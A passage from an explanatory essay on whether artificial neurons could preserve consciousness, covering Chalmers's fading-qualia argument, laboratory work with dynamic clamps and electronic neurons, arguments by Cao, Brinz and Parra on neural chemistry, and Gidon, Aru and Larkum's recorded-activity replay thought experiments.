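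People in the middle of the series would still insist they were conscious. Mogensen does not think this conflicts with the evidence that conscious people judge their experience accurately, because that evidence comes from people who were definitely conscious.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. On their view, there must be one neuron whose replacement ends the experience while it is still vivid. To show that this need not be absurd, Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. What carries an experience might likewise degrade without changing what the person experiences, until it can no longer carry any experience.

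The proposal faces a problem if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. One might then expect Joe to hear the crowd normally and see nothing, while insisting that he sees the uniforms. That would be a worse failure of introspection than seeing pink and reporting red. To avoid it, Mogensen has to assume that activity in one part of the brain can be conscious only as part of a pattern across the brain. Replacing the visual neurons would then make it unclear whether Joe was conscious at all, rather than removing his sight and leaving his hearing.

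Mogensen calls this assumption, a form of holism, the greatest weakness of the proposal. Chalmers cannot easily reject it, because he accepts a form of holism himself. Critics who reject holism often think that activity in a small area at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. Because people may be unable to report an experience produced this way, these critics have a separate reason to doubt that people always notice their own experiences. Mogensen's proposal therefore shows that sceptics can consistently reject the fading argument if they also accept holism and either borderline consciousness or a hidden cut-off. It gives no independent evidence that experience depends on biological material.

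### Matching the laboratory record to the premises

The experiments with dynamic clamps and electronic neurons bear on these premises very unevenly:

| Premise | Relevant experiments | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A device can replace a neuron | Simulated potassium currents restored spike broadening in a sea slug neuron; an electronic neuron restored a lobster rhythm | Most other inputs and outputs, including chemical ones |
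| 2. The replacement can be repeated throughout a brain | Replacement of single neurons in small circuits | Whether errors accumulate over many replacements |
| 3. Behaviour and judgement stay the same | Recovery of spike patterns and rhythms | Behaviour of a whole animal, and any judgement |
| 4. Experience would not change unnoticed | None | The whole premise |

Dynamic-clamp experiments support premise 1 mainly for single currents, because a living neuron still does everything else. A hybrid circuit goes further by replacing a whole cell that helps produce a rhythm, but the other cells in the circuit are still living neurons. The fully artificial neuron fitted to rat cells got the timing of many spikes wrong, and there are biological reasons to doubt that an electrical copy could ever be fully equivalent to a living neuron.

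There is much less evidence for premise 2. In a lobster ganglion, living cells can compensate for one artificial neuron's errors, but a brain made entirely of artificial neurons would have no living cells to do this.

Dynamic-clamp experiments usually use isolated ganglia, cultured cells or brain slices. None of these can report an experience or form a judgement about one, so they cannot test the part of premise 3 that is most important to the argument. The experiments can show that a circuit's rhythm has been restored, but this is only a distant substitute for a person saying that the uniforms still look red.

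The lack of reports is not the main obstacle to testing premise 4. Suppose that a future experimenter replaced part of a conscious person's brain with a perfect functional equivalent and recorded everything the person did and said. Call these observations D. Let K be the hypothesis that experience was kept, and F the hypothesis that it faded while the brain's function stayed the same. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the experiment:

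P(K | D) / P(F | D) = [P(D | K) / P(D | F)] × [P(K) / P(F)]

Under both hypotheses the brain's function did not change, so both predict the same voltages, behaviour and reports. The ratio P(D | K)/P(D | F) is therefore 1. Someone who began with odds of three to one in favour of K would still have those odds afterwards. Chalmers says there is no point in performing the dancing-qualia experiment because "we know what the result will be". He expects that he would report a constant shade of red and, as a result, become more convinced that organization determines qualia. But a person whose qualia were dancing would give the same report and become equally convinced.

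Laboratory success can still make the conclusion more credible to someone who already finds premise 4 plausible. If this person gives premises 1 to 3 a joint probability of 0.5, and premise 4 an independent probability of 0.6, the probability that all four are true is 0.3. If better artificial neurons raised the joint probability of premises 1 to 3 to 0.9, the probability of all four would rise to 0.54. Even perfect engineering could not raise it above 0.6, because none of these experiments would change the probability of premise 4.

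Failure is no more informative about that premise. If an electronic neuron did not restore the lobster's rhythm, or if a patient with an implant reported that colours had gone dim, the device might have sent the wrong signals. K and F both assume a device that sends the right signals, so the experimenter would have learned something about premise 1. They would need to build a better neuron before asking about experience again.

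## What an electrical copy leaves out, and whether it matters

The replacement argument requires a device that matches a neuron in everything the rest of the brain depends on. The dynamic clamp matches only electrical effects. Prinz and colleagues point out that when it simulates a calcium channel, the calcium concentration inside the cell does not rise as it would with a real channel. An ordinary electrode supplies the charge mostly as potassium instead of calcium.

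Prinz and Cudmore add that channel proteins take part in chemical signalling, some through protein kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins) and others through direct contact with other proteins. A simulated channel leaves out this signalling because it has no protein.

An ion current can have a tiny electrical effect and a large chemical one. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, small bulges on the dendrites. A spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres and a typical resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomolar contains about six free calcium ions. A calcium current of 1 picoampere lasting 1 millisecond brings in about 3,100 more. In a cell of 100 picofarads, that charge changes the membrane potential by only 0.01 mV. Proteins in the spine quickly bind most of the calcium, but the free concentration can still rise to many times its resting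 level. A copy that left out this current could reproduce the cell's voltage almost perfectly and still miss a strong chemical signal.

### From calcium to a changed synapse

Physiologists know the effects of this calcium best at excitatory synapses in the hippocampus. One receptor there, the NMDA receptor, is a channel that opens in response to glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks it at rest. If the receiving cell is already depolarised when glutamate arrives, the magnesium leaves and calcium enters the cell.

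The calcium binds to a protein called calmodulin, which activates an enzyme called CaMKII. This enzyme has about 12 subunits, which can attach phosphate groups to one another, keeping the enzyme active after the calcium level has fallen. Active CaMKII helps add glutamate receptors to the synapse, so later spikes from the same input produce a larger response. This strengthening is called long-term potentiation. Calcium also starts signals that reach the nucleus and switch on genes, and the cell needs the resulting proteins for the strengthening to last more than a few hours.

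Several experiments have separated the effects of calcium from those of voltage. In 1983, physiologists injected hippocampal neurons with EGTA, which binds calcium, and this prevented long-term potentiation. In 1988, others used light to release calcium inside such neurons, and the synapses grew stronger. In 1998, geneticists changed one amino acid in the CaMKII of mice. Calcium could still activate the enzyme, but the enzyme could no longer keep itself active. The mice lacked this kind of potentiation in the part of the hippocampus tested, and they failed to learn the position of a hidden platform in a pool.

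The mouse experiment is strong evidence that this chemistry matters for learning, but weaker evidence about any one synapse, because the mice had the altered enzyme in many parts of the brain throughout their lives.

A simulated NMDA current in a living cell might still have chemical effects, because it could depolarise the membrane and open the cell's own calcium channels. Some calcium would then enter, though probably at the wrong places. A wholly electronic neuron has no calcium channels, so to learn as the original did, it would need another process to strengthen the right connections at the right times.

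### Messengers, glia, electric fields and repair

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, points to many brain processes other than all-or-nothing electrical signals. Some neurons make nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and reaches cells the neuron has no synapse with. In a 2008 study that Cao cites, active neurons in the auditory brainstem released nitric oxide, which reduced potassium currents in those neurons and in inactive neighbours and made their spikes longer. An electronic neuron connected only to the original's synaptic partners would not send this signal.

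Neuromodulators pose a different problem, because the copy has to detect them. In a 1995 experiment that Prinz and colleagues cite, dopamine changed two currents in a crustacean motor neuron, which shifted when in the rhythm the neuron fired. A dynamic clamp can imitate both changes, but the experimenter has to decide when to make them.

Signalling also overlaps with energy use. ATP, the molecule that powers a neuron's ion pumps, also acts as a transmitter, and adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down, has its own receptors. Cao notes that guanosine, a similar molecule, also affects neurons but shares only some of adenosine's effects. An engineer therefore could not simply substitute one for the other.

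Glia signal to neurons as well. In experiments that Cao cites, glutamate from glial cells synchronised neurons in slices of hippocampus, and glia called astrocytes directly controlled startle responses in living fruit flies. A replacement neuron would have to respond to these cells and send them the signals they normally receive.

Neurons can also influence each other through the weak electric fields their currents produce, which is called ephaptic coupling. Physiologists reported in 2011 that such fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than 0.5 mV in slices of rat cortex, yet the neurons still tended to fire in time with slow changes in the field. If their sodium conductance rose as steeply with voltage as the squid axon's, 0.5 mV would change it by about 13 per cent, which could matter in a cell close to threshold. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain's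 Electric Fields* raises the possibility that these fields are the main mechanism of consciousness. An effect on spike timing is not evidence for that, but it is something else a copy would need to reproduce.

Finally, neurons repair and adjust themselves. They continually replace their proteins, and they grow some synapses and remove others. In 1998, experimenters blocked inhibition in cultures of rat cortex, which at first made the neurons fire faster. Over two days the neurons weakened their excitatory synapses, and their firing rate returned almost to its earlier level. An electronic neuron with fixed settings might match a living one at first but stop matching it within days.

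The usual laboratory preparations make some of these omissions hard to notice. Cao points out that neurons grown in dissociated cultures have unusual sets of receptors, and that neurons in slices often oscillate in ways rarely seen in a living brain. A copy that perfectly matched a neuron in such a preparation could therefore still fail in an intact animal.

### Cao's argument about what can replace a neuron

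Cao argues that the more a part has to do, the fewer things can do it. Philosophers who say that many materials could do a neuron's job often have a simple job in mind, such as adding up inputs and firing above a threshold, which a few transistors could do. But a neuron also has to respond to many chemicals, release others, supply itself with energy and alter its own structure, all at the right speed and in a very small space. The same molecules often serve several of these purposes at once. Something that met all these demands might have to be built much like a neuron.

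Cao also counts a neuron's changes to its own state as outputs, because they alter how it will respond in future. A device that matched every spike today but did not undergo the same changes would stop matching later. The whole neuron may not be the right unit to copy, because some dendrites produce local spikes that release transmitter but rarely affect the cell body. A copy of the voltage at the cell body would miss those outputs.

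One reply is that no single material has to do everything. The device could use a sensor for dopamine, a source of nitric oxide and a computer to work out the response, much like the transducers and chips in Chalmers's thought experiment. Cao answers that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A device that had to do this for a whole neuron might be impossible to build in the space and time available, even though a computer could run the calculation in principle.

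The disagreement therefore depends on how much detail the device needs. A few equations for calcium and CaMKII may be enough to predict how much a synapse will strengthen, without a model of each protein's shape. Cao's argument about the resources required is strong only if simplified equations fail. Some philosophers also hold that differences between components can compensate for one another, as different conductances did in the simulated lobster circuits. But all those circuits contained the same kinds of channel, so they are better evidence that the amounts of each channel can vary than that the materials can.

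Cao treats this as a question of probability. Putnam thought multiple realizability was overwhelmingly likely, and Cao thinks it is much less likely than that. Cao's doubts apply mainly to the full range of what a brain does in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing a narrow ability under restricted conditions, because fewer properties of the neurons matter.

Cao's argument is about what engineers can build, and Cao says it is compatible with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts this position with Ned Block's. Cao thinks biology may be necessary because nothing else can perform the functions, whereas Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond any function it performs, so even a perfect functional copy might lack experience. If Cao is right, premise 1 of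 the replacement argument fails for electronic parts. On Block's view, that premise might be true, but premise 4 or the conclusion would fail.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta reaches a conclusion close to Cao's in the 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, quotes Chirimuuta's view that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron would be "something more like a duplicate", far from the electronic parts that Chalmers imagined. The Brains Blog's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* replies that Chirimuuta grants that conscious artificial networks are logically possible and disputes only whether the laws of nature allow them. It also asks why a model could not include extra parameters, for example for glia, and why something non-biological could not realise them. This is a fair challenge, since listing missing processes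 does not show that any of them is impossible to imitate, but even if a model included them, it would remain an open question whether anyone could build a device that works that way inside a brain.

### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

Brinz makes the difference between a model and a device more precise by distinguishing simulation from duplication. A system simulates a target if its measurable states map onto the states of a mathematical model of the target. To duplicate the target, the system must also have the physical properties that the model describes, and those properties must change through the same kinds of physical process.

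Brinz illustrates this with a model of a forest fire in which each burning tree ignites its neighbours. A laptop running the model only simulates the fire, because charges in its memory stand for trees. If students light and remove candles on a chessboard according to the model's rules, the candles really burn, but the students spread the fire themselves. If they replace the candles with matches close enough to light each other, the board duplicates the fire in the respects the model describes.

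For the brain, Brinz uses a 2008 model with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. It includes some of the chemistry that an electrical copy leaves out. In simplified notation, the strength s of each synapse follows

dc/dt = −c/τ + (a change after each pair of spikes)

ds/dt = c·d

Here c is the activation of an enzyme involved in plasticity, τ is the time constant with which c decays, and d is the concentration of dopamine. Spikes on the two sides of the synapse change c, but the synapse's strength changes only if dopamine arrives before c has decayed. If τ is one second, a pulse of dopamine that arrives one second after the spikes has 37 per cent of the effect it would have had immediately. So two extra variables are enough to make learning depend on both earlier spikes and a chemical signal.

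A computer can calculate d without containing any dopamine. A duplicate would need real dopamine, and Brinz derives five other criteria from the same model. Existing devices meet most of them separately:

| Criterion | Brinz's example |
|---|---|
| Very many parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses | SpiNNaker2, with up to 10 million hardware neurons |
| Spikes | Mahowald and Douglas's silicon neuron |
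| Changes driven by the movement of ions | A chip that uses ion concentration gradients |
| Synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes | An organic device connected to dopamine-releasing cells |
| Short-term and long-term plasticity | Memristors |
| The right connections between the parts | Possibly none |

Brinz concludes that no existing device comes close to meeting all six together. Some devices get too much credit for meeting even one. For example, SpiNNaker2 is digital, so its neurons are largely calculations, and Brinz argues elsewhere in the paper that digital calculations do not have the properties they represent, since a simulated voltage can double without any voltage in the computer's memory doubling.

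Whether a device counts as a duplicate also depends on the model used for the comparison. An artificial heart duplicates a real heart in a model of blood flow but not in a model of its cells. Brinz suggests that duplicating the brain's computations, without its biology, may be enough for many mental abilities, and that analogue chips with memristors are candidates for doing this on a small scale. We cannot tell from the definition of duplication which model is right for consciousness. Someone who thinks experience depends on ion movements would use a different model from someone who thinks it depends on patterns of spikes, so they would count different devices as duplicates.

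### Parra on electric fields and speed

In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) argues that anyone who ignores processes such as ephaptic coupling should have to show that those processes are irrelevant, rather than assume that the extra complexity does not matter. Parra also rejects the defence that engineers could add as much detail as necessary. Parra argues that the brain's physical fields process information almost instantly, so a slower device that gives the right answer late is not equivalent. Even a self-driving car that always recognises pedestrians correctly fails if it takes seconds to do so.

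Timing matters, but a device has time to calculate the electric field's effect on a neuron, because the field crosses a human brain in nanoseconds, whereas ion channels take tens of microseconds or longer to respond. The number of interactions is a greater problem, since every neuron contributes to the field around many others. A simulation of a whole brain would have to calculate or approximate all these contributions. A physical replacement might avoid much of the calculation by passing a suitable current through the surrounding fluid and letting the real field act on its neighbours. Parra's point therefore counts more against simulating a brain on a computer than against replacing neurons in a real brain.

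Parra also argues that a simulation is reliable only within limits. A model of flowing water can leave out individual atoms, but it will not predict what happens when a beam of electrons passes through the water. A simulation that covered every situation would have to model the deepest level of physics, and this could take longer than the age of the universe even for some simple systems.

This is a good objection if the copy must match the original under every possible condition. Parra cites evidence that xenon is a weaker anaesthetic when its atomic nuclei have spin, a quantum property. An artificial neuron that responded the same way to both kinds of xenon would fail that test. But few people would think this failure alone could remove someone's experience of a basketball game. The replacement argument needs equivalence only for the inputs that matter to the brain, and it is hard to decide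 which those are.

In a comment on Parra's post, Mitchell Porter, who is sympathetic to quantum theories of mind, points out that these hidden processes may only require a more detailed simulation. They do not by themselves refute the idea that the mind is a computation. Parra answers that if consciousness is a physical substance or field, no simulation that leaves out the finer levels can be conscious. Here Parra changes the subject from whether engineers can build an equivalent to whether it would have experience, and also assumes a theory of consciousness that complexity alone does not support.

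In another comment, Derek Shiller argues that if experience depended on quantum effects that had no specific influence on the brain's larger-scale activity, it would be hard to explain how people's beliefs about their experience could be sensitive to it.

### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru take a position between functionalism and the view that only living things can be conscious. In their summary, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026), they describe three features of computation in the brain. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It is "scale-inseparable", because ion channels, dendrites and whole circuits affect one another so that software cannot be cleanly separated from hardware. It is also metabolically grounded, because a limited energy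 supply shapes how the brain works.

They claim that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a machine may need the same kind of physical organisation. They do not claim that consciousness needs carbon or living cells. An analogue neuron that produces spikes from continuous currents already has a simple version of the hybrid feature, but little that corresponds to the other two.

Critics have questioned each feature. SelfAwarePatterns' *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) argues that a digital system can represent continuous quantities if its rounding errors are smaller than the original system's variability. For example, a 16-bit signal covering 200 mV has steps of about 0.003 mV, whereas the synaptic background in Chance and colleagues' experiments made neurons fluctuate by a few millivolts. The same critic says engineers separate software from hardware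 to make machines easier to understand and maintain. Evolution did not require this separation, so its absence in the brain may have nothing to do with consciousness.

NeuroLogica Blog's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) accepts the first two features as a good description of the brain but suggests that the energy limit is incidental, since an artificial system could face different physical limits, or hardly any, and still be conscious. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects more broadly that Milinkovic and Aru have not yet fully shown why any of the three features should be part of consciousness rather than just part of how living brains happen to produce it.

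Milinkovic and Aru point out that experience and brain activity are both unified, coherent over time and sensitive to context. This resemblance makes a connection plausible, but a different kind of system might have the same general properties, which is the main gap in the proposal. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point about metabolism and bodily regulation. A simulated process differs physically from the biological one but may still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone does not show that biology is necessary.

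*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the stronger view that metabolism itself is decisive for consciousness and causal organisation alone is not enough. Drawing on work by Nasuto and Bishop, it argues that even living neurons do not automatically give a machine meaningful states if the machine uses them only as material. On this view, consciousness depends on an organism maintaining itself and having something at stake. A perfect electronic replacement for one neuron would still lack what matters unless it took part in that self-maintenance. This is a claim about what consciousness is, so recovering a voltage or a rhythm is not evidence for or against it.

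Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, offer a way to separate these disputes. They ask which level of a system's organisation is critical for consciousness, with levels ranging from its behaviour down to its causal structure and its life as an organism. They then treat claims about materials as limits on what can realise the organisation at each level. On this approach, how much calcium matters depends partly on which level is critical. Calcium might not matter if the critical level is the brain's overall computation, but it might be essential if the critical level is the organism's regulation of itself.

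### What crude copies can tolerate

Crude copies, such as the lobster's electronic neuron and the equations fitted to rat neurons, have worked at least partly. They are the best evidence that a copy need not be a near-duplicate. Many biological details evidently make little difference to some of the things neurons do. Random errors smaller than the brain's own noise may not matter either, as the reader who commented on Mogensen's article suggested.

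But the lobster and chip experiments tested only a few outputs over a short time. The electronic neuron did not have to learn anything for the lobster rhythm, and the living neurons around it still supplied their own chemistry. An omission that doesn't affect a rhythm over several minutes could ruin a memory the next day. Crude copies therefore show that the detail needed depends on the task, and Cao says the same about narrow abilities.

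Not every omitted process needs its own molecular model. In the equations that Brinz discusses, one variable represents the activation of a complicated enzyme. If a device with that variable learned as well as the living synapse, its designers could ignore much of the enzyme's structure. If it didn't, they could add another variable and test it again. This makes the finer simulation a practical research programme for many processes, although it may end up needing many variables.

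### Restoring the voltage without the chemistry

Robinson and Kawai recognised in 1993 that the dynamic clamp's inability to copy chemical effects can be useful. To find out whether an omitted process matters, an experimenter could block a neuron's calcium channels, restore their current with the clamp, and test whether the animal can still learn.

Suppose that the blocked channels are in a neuron that the animal needs for a particular kind of learning. Four groups would be enough for a basic test:

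| Group | Calcium channels | Electrical effect | Calcium inside the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Natural | Natural |
| 2 | Blocked | Missing | Missing |
| 3 | Blocked | Restored by dynamic clamp | Missing |
| 4 | Blocked | Restored by dynamic clamp | Restored by releasing calcium with light |

If group 2 cannot learn but group 3 learns as well as group 1, the channels' electrical effect is enough to learn this task. If group 3 fails and group 4 succeeds, the calcium matters. If groups 3 and 4 both fail, the result is ambiguous, because the drug or electrode may have damaged the cell, or the light may have released the calcium in the wrong place.

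The comparison has to last for days. In 2006, physiologists gave pond snails a single training trial with food, and certain large neurons became persistently depolarised only 16 to 24 hours later. An experiment that ended after an hour would have missed this change, which lasted as long as the memory of the training. A long test could also reveal slower failures, such as a neuron that does not adjust its synapses after its activity changes.

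Keeping an electrode in one neuron of a moving animal for days would be very difficult, and the current would still enter at only one point. Geneticists might avoid both problems by replacing the channels with altered ones that pass the same current but very little calcium. They would need to switch the new channels on in adulthood, so that the brain could not adapt to them during development.

Even if the animals failed to learn without calcium, a replacement neuron might not need to contain it. Experimenters could test this by having a computer calculate how much calcium would have entered and what the enzymes would have done, then adjust the strength of an artificial synapse to match. If the animals' learning and behaviour recovered for days or weeks, the calculation would have replaced the chemical process for that task. If not, the experimenters could restore the real calcium to check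 whether their equations had missed something.

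## Playing recorded activity back into neurons, 2022–2025

In another thought experiment, experimenters record how every neuron fires during an experience, and later force each one to fire the same way again, whatever its neighbours do. This keeps the living neurons and their activity but removes the interactions between them, the reverse of replacing a neuron with an electronic one, which changes only the material. If the activity is enough for consciousness, the experience should return.

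### Zuboff's divided brain

The idea goes back to Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981), in which a man's body is rotting away. Scientist friends keep his brain alive in a bath and use electrodes to produce the firing patterns that pleasant situations would normally cause. They all believe that a person's experience depends only on the pattern of neural firing.

One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The friends consider connecting the halves by wire or radio, but signals would take longer to cross than before, which would disturb the pattern. They instead fit each half with a cartridge that delivers, at the right moments, the impulses the other half would have sent. Neither half now affects the other, but each goes through the activity it would have had in a whole brain.

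A sceptic named Cassander objects that the friends keep dropping conditions that normally accompany an experience, first the closeness of the two halves and then the causal connection between them. Later the friends run the two halves on different days. Each time, they answer that no neuron could register the difference. A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath and operator.

An operator named Spoilar then sees that if it doesn't matter where a neuron is, what makes it fire or which neuron of a given type it is, the neurons in ordinary heads already supply the firings needed for every possible experience. Spoilar's own experiences, including those that taught Spoilar about neurons, might depend on nothing more than such scattered firings. The theory would then undermine the evidence for it. The story gives a reason to think that at least one of Cassander's conditions is essential,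 but it doesn't show which.

### Recording and replaying a whole brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, rebuilt the story with methods that physiologists already use on single cells. They start from the hypothesis that action potentials cause consciousness. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every action potential in her brain. Three manipulations follow:

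1. **Replay.** A voltage clamp on each cell body forces the neuron through its recorded voltages and overrides its other inputs. The participant's motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button.
2. **Disconnection.** Light blocks specially modified receptors at every synapse in the brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but the clamps still make them fire on schedule. The connections to the spinal cord still work, so she presses the button again.
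3. **Separation.** A surgeon cuts out the visual cortex and moves it away, while the replay continues in both parts. Further cuts eventually leave single neurons scattered in different places.

After each step, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the participant sees green. Answering "no" at the first step means accepting that the same firing can occur with or without the experience, and so giving up the hypothesis. Someone who answers "yes" will find it hard to switch to "no" at a later step, because the clamps have already removed the neurons' influence on one another's firing, so blocking or cutting the synapses doesn't change any spikes. But answering "yes" at every step means accepting that scattered cells can see green.

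Physiologists have replayed a recorded action potential into one side of a squid's giant synapse, and the response on the other side almost matched the original. Doing this to a whole brain is far beyond current methods. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues cite had 65,536 channels, about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain.

SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports an informal Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro about a similar experiment. About 70 per cent of respondents thought the experience would survive the replay, 28 per cent thought it would survive blocked synapses, and 24 per cent thought it would survive scattering. The largest drop came with blocking the synapses, which changes no spikes. SelfAwarePatterns suggests that blocking may matter because it prevents synapses from changing in strength and leaving a memory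 of the replay.

Blocking the synapses also affects the dendrites. They receive their usual synaptic currents during the first replay but not after the synapses are blocked, and a clamp at the cell body cannot restore the voltage throughout the branches. Gidon and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that the experimenter could also record and replay other processes, such as calcium concentrations and the activity of glia. For the dendrites, this would take electrodes all over every neuron, which is possible in a thought experiment. Without this additional replay, a person who answers "no" at the second step can point to a real change inside the cells.

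Gidon and colleagues also estimate what several theories of consciousness imply:

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | When the experience should end |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | The possible causal interactions among a system's parts | Replay |
| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Separation |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | Perhaps never |
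| Global neuronal workspace theory | Broadcasting information across the brain | Perhaps never |

Supporters of the last two theories could add the requirement that neurons cause each other to fire. Gidon and colleagues ask what would justify this requirement, since a heart whose cells were all under replay would still pump blood. The comparison works only if activity produces consciousness the way a heartbeat moves blood. Someone who thinks that experience consists in the interactions between neurons would say that replay removes the experience.

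### Five simulated neurons

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) wanted to test computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. They simulated a minimal visual cortex of five identical Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, labelled a to e, in a ring. Each neuron received input from the three before it, so d received input from a, b and c. Each incoming spike opened a conductance of 5 nS that decayed with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. To prevent runaway firing, each spike arriving at a synapse between cortical neurons also halved that synapse's strength, which then recovered with a time constant of one second.

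Two input nodes represented the visual part of the thalamus. One node drove neuron a and the other drove neuron b. Green light switched on both nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red light switched on only b's node, and only b fired. Blue light switched on only a's node, and only a fired. Gidon and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that this "hue-computation" is conscious. They did not claim that five neurons can see green, and they invited readers to substitute any larger computation they prefer.

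They recorded the five voltages under green light and replayed them through a simulated voltage clamp on each neuron. The clamp injected current only when the neuron's voltage differed from the recording.

| Light during the green replay | Current from the clamps | Neurons that fired |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replaced the missing input to a and b | All five |
| Red | Replaced the missing input to a | All five |
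| Green | None | All five |

The simulation confirms how such a clamp behaves. It does not measure experience, and nor did the 2022 replay, which was only a thought experiment. Any conclusion about consciousness therefore depends on the philosophical argument that Gidon and colleagues base on the simulation.

### When the clamp injects no current

When the light matches the recording, the neurons drive one another as they would without the clamps. But if the light had been red, the clamps would still have forced the neurons to respond as they do to green. Without the clamps, each of the four on-off combinations of the two input nodes produces a different response: no neuron fires, only a fires, only b fires, or all five fire. With the clamps, all five fire whatever the input, so the network computes a constant function.

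Gidon and colleagues distinguish two cases in which a clamp leaves the neurons' activity unchanged. In "Nothing type I" the amplifier is off, and in "Nothing type II" it is on but has nothing to correct. A functionalist who defines a computation by its responses to all possible inputs has to say that the clamp degrades the computation in the second case. If the experience consists in that computation, the clamp should also alter or abolish the experience, even though the neurons' activity is the same.

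They call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only what would have happened with other inputs. They conclude that there is a gap between what a brain is doing and what it is computing, and that this challenges the view that consciousness arises from computation in brains or machines. They also consider it riskier to treat unconscious machines as conscious than to make the opposite mistake.

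The idle clamp does make a physical difference to how each neuron would respond. If the clamp injects a current proportional to the error, the membrane equation becomes

C dV/dt = −Σ g(V − E) + G(V_rec − V)

where V_rec is the recorded voltage at that moment and G is the strength of the clamp. The last term has the same form as an ion channel's, with a conductance of G and a reversal potential that follows the recording. When V equals V_rec the current is zero, as it is through a real channel at its reversal potential, but the conductance is still there. The model neurons had a resting conductance of 20 nS, so a pulse of 100 picoamperes would eventually depolarise one by 5 mV. With G at 1,980 nS, it would do so by only 0.05 mV.

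In living tissue the clamp would never be completely idle, because neurons are noisy. Gidon and colleagues say that a replay would have to cancel the present noise and restore the recorded noise. The paradox therefore requires a system that can repeat its activity exactly. Digital computers can do this, so the noise in neurons is little help to functionalists who think that such computers could be conscious.

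### Why a computation includes what did not happen

If a computation were only the sequence of states that actually occurs, as a functionalist might say to avoid the paradox, almost anything would compute. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, discusses Hilary Putnam's example of a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If we label a rock's condition A in the first minute after 12:00, B in the second, A in the third and so on until 12:07, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does.

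Chalmers replies that the labels must fit every transition in the machine's rules, including those that never occur in a particular run. If the rules take C to D, the rock must have a condition corresponding to C that would reliably lead to one corresponding to D. This requirement is still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it. Chalmers therefore also requires the system to have separate parts whose states depend on one another in the right way.

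The five neurons meet this requirement when the clamps are off, because each neuron's next state depends on the others and on the light:

next sᵢ = fᵢ(s₁, …, s₅, u)

With the clamps on, the rule for each neuron is effectively

next sᵢ = rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ is the recording for that neuron and t is the time since the replay began. The two rules give the same states under green light and different states under red.

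Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) had reached a similar paradox from the opposite direction. Maudlin imagines a computer called Klara that stores each binary digit in a water trough, which is either full or empty. A simple mechanical arm then repeats what Klara did to the troughs in one run. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so it computes nothing of interest. Maudlin then attaches a stopped copy of Klara to each trough, with a float that would start the copy if the water level differed from that in the original run. The whole machine, called Olympia, would now respond correctly to any initial contents, so it counts as running Klara's program. But when it repeats the original run, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

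Adding Maudlin's idle machinery to a replay turns it into a computation. The idle clamp does the reverse, and in both cases the relevant activity stays the same. *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* describes the resulting conflict. If a computation must be sensitive to other inputs, rocks no longer count as computers, but experience then seems to depend on more than physical activity. Bishop pressed this objection against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002). The 2025 simulation sharpens the conflict in one respect, because the idle clamp leaves the neurons' own interactions in place, whereas Olympia's arm replaces Klara's normal workings.

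### Accepting that unused alternatives matter

Functionalists can accept that experience depends partly on what a system would have done. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that an artificial neuron that does not fire still carries information. It does so only because it could have fired. Possible interactions already matter in integrated information theory, which implies that a brain could be conscious while all its neurons were silent. Gidon and colleagues therefore say that their eraser does not formally challenge the theory, although the result remains counterintuitive.

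The philosopher Colin Klein has used anaesthesia to argue that idle mechanisms do not matter to consciousness, according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*. Anaesthetics presumably remove consciousness by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. This is good evidence that active mechanisms matter, but weak evidence that idle ones do not, because a functionalist also expects experience to end when a drug stops the computation. A drug that blocked only idle mechanisms would provide a better test, but a person's report could not settle the question, because the drug would not change the activity that produces the report.

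Accepting the paradox is especially awkward for anyone who defends the fading-qualia argument. If idle clamps covered only the visual cortex and abolished the experience of green, the rest of the brain would still work normally and receive the usual signals, so the person would sincerely judge that the light looks green. Chalmers found this kind of unnoticed loss implausible in a brain half made of silicon.

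### Leaving the idle clamp out

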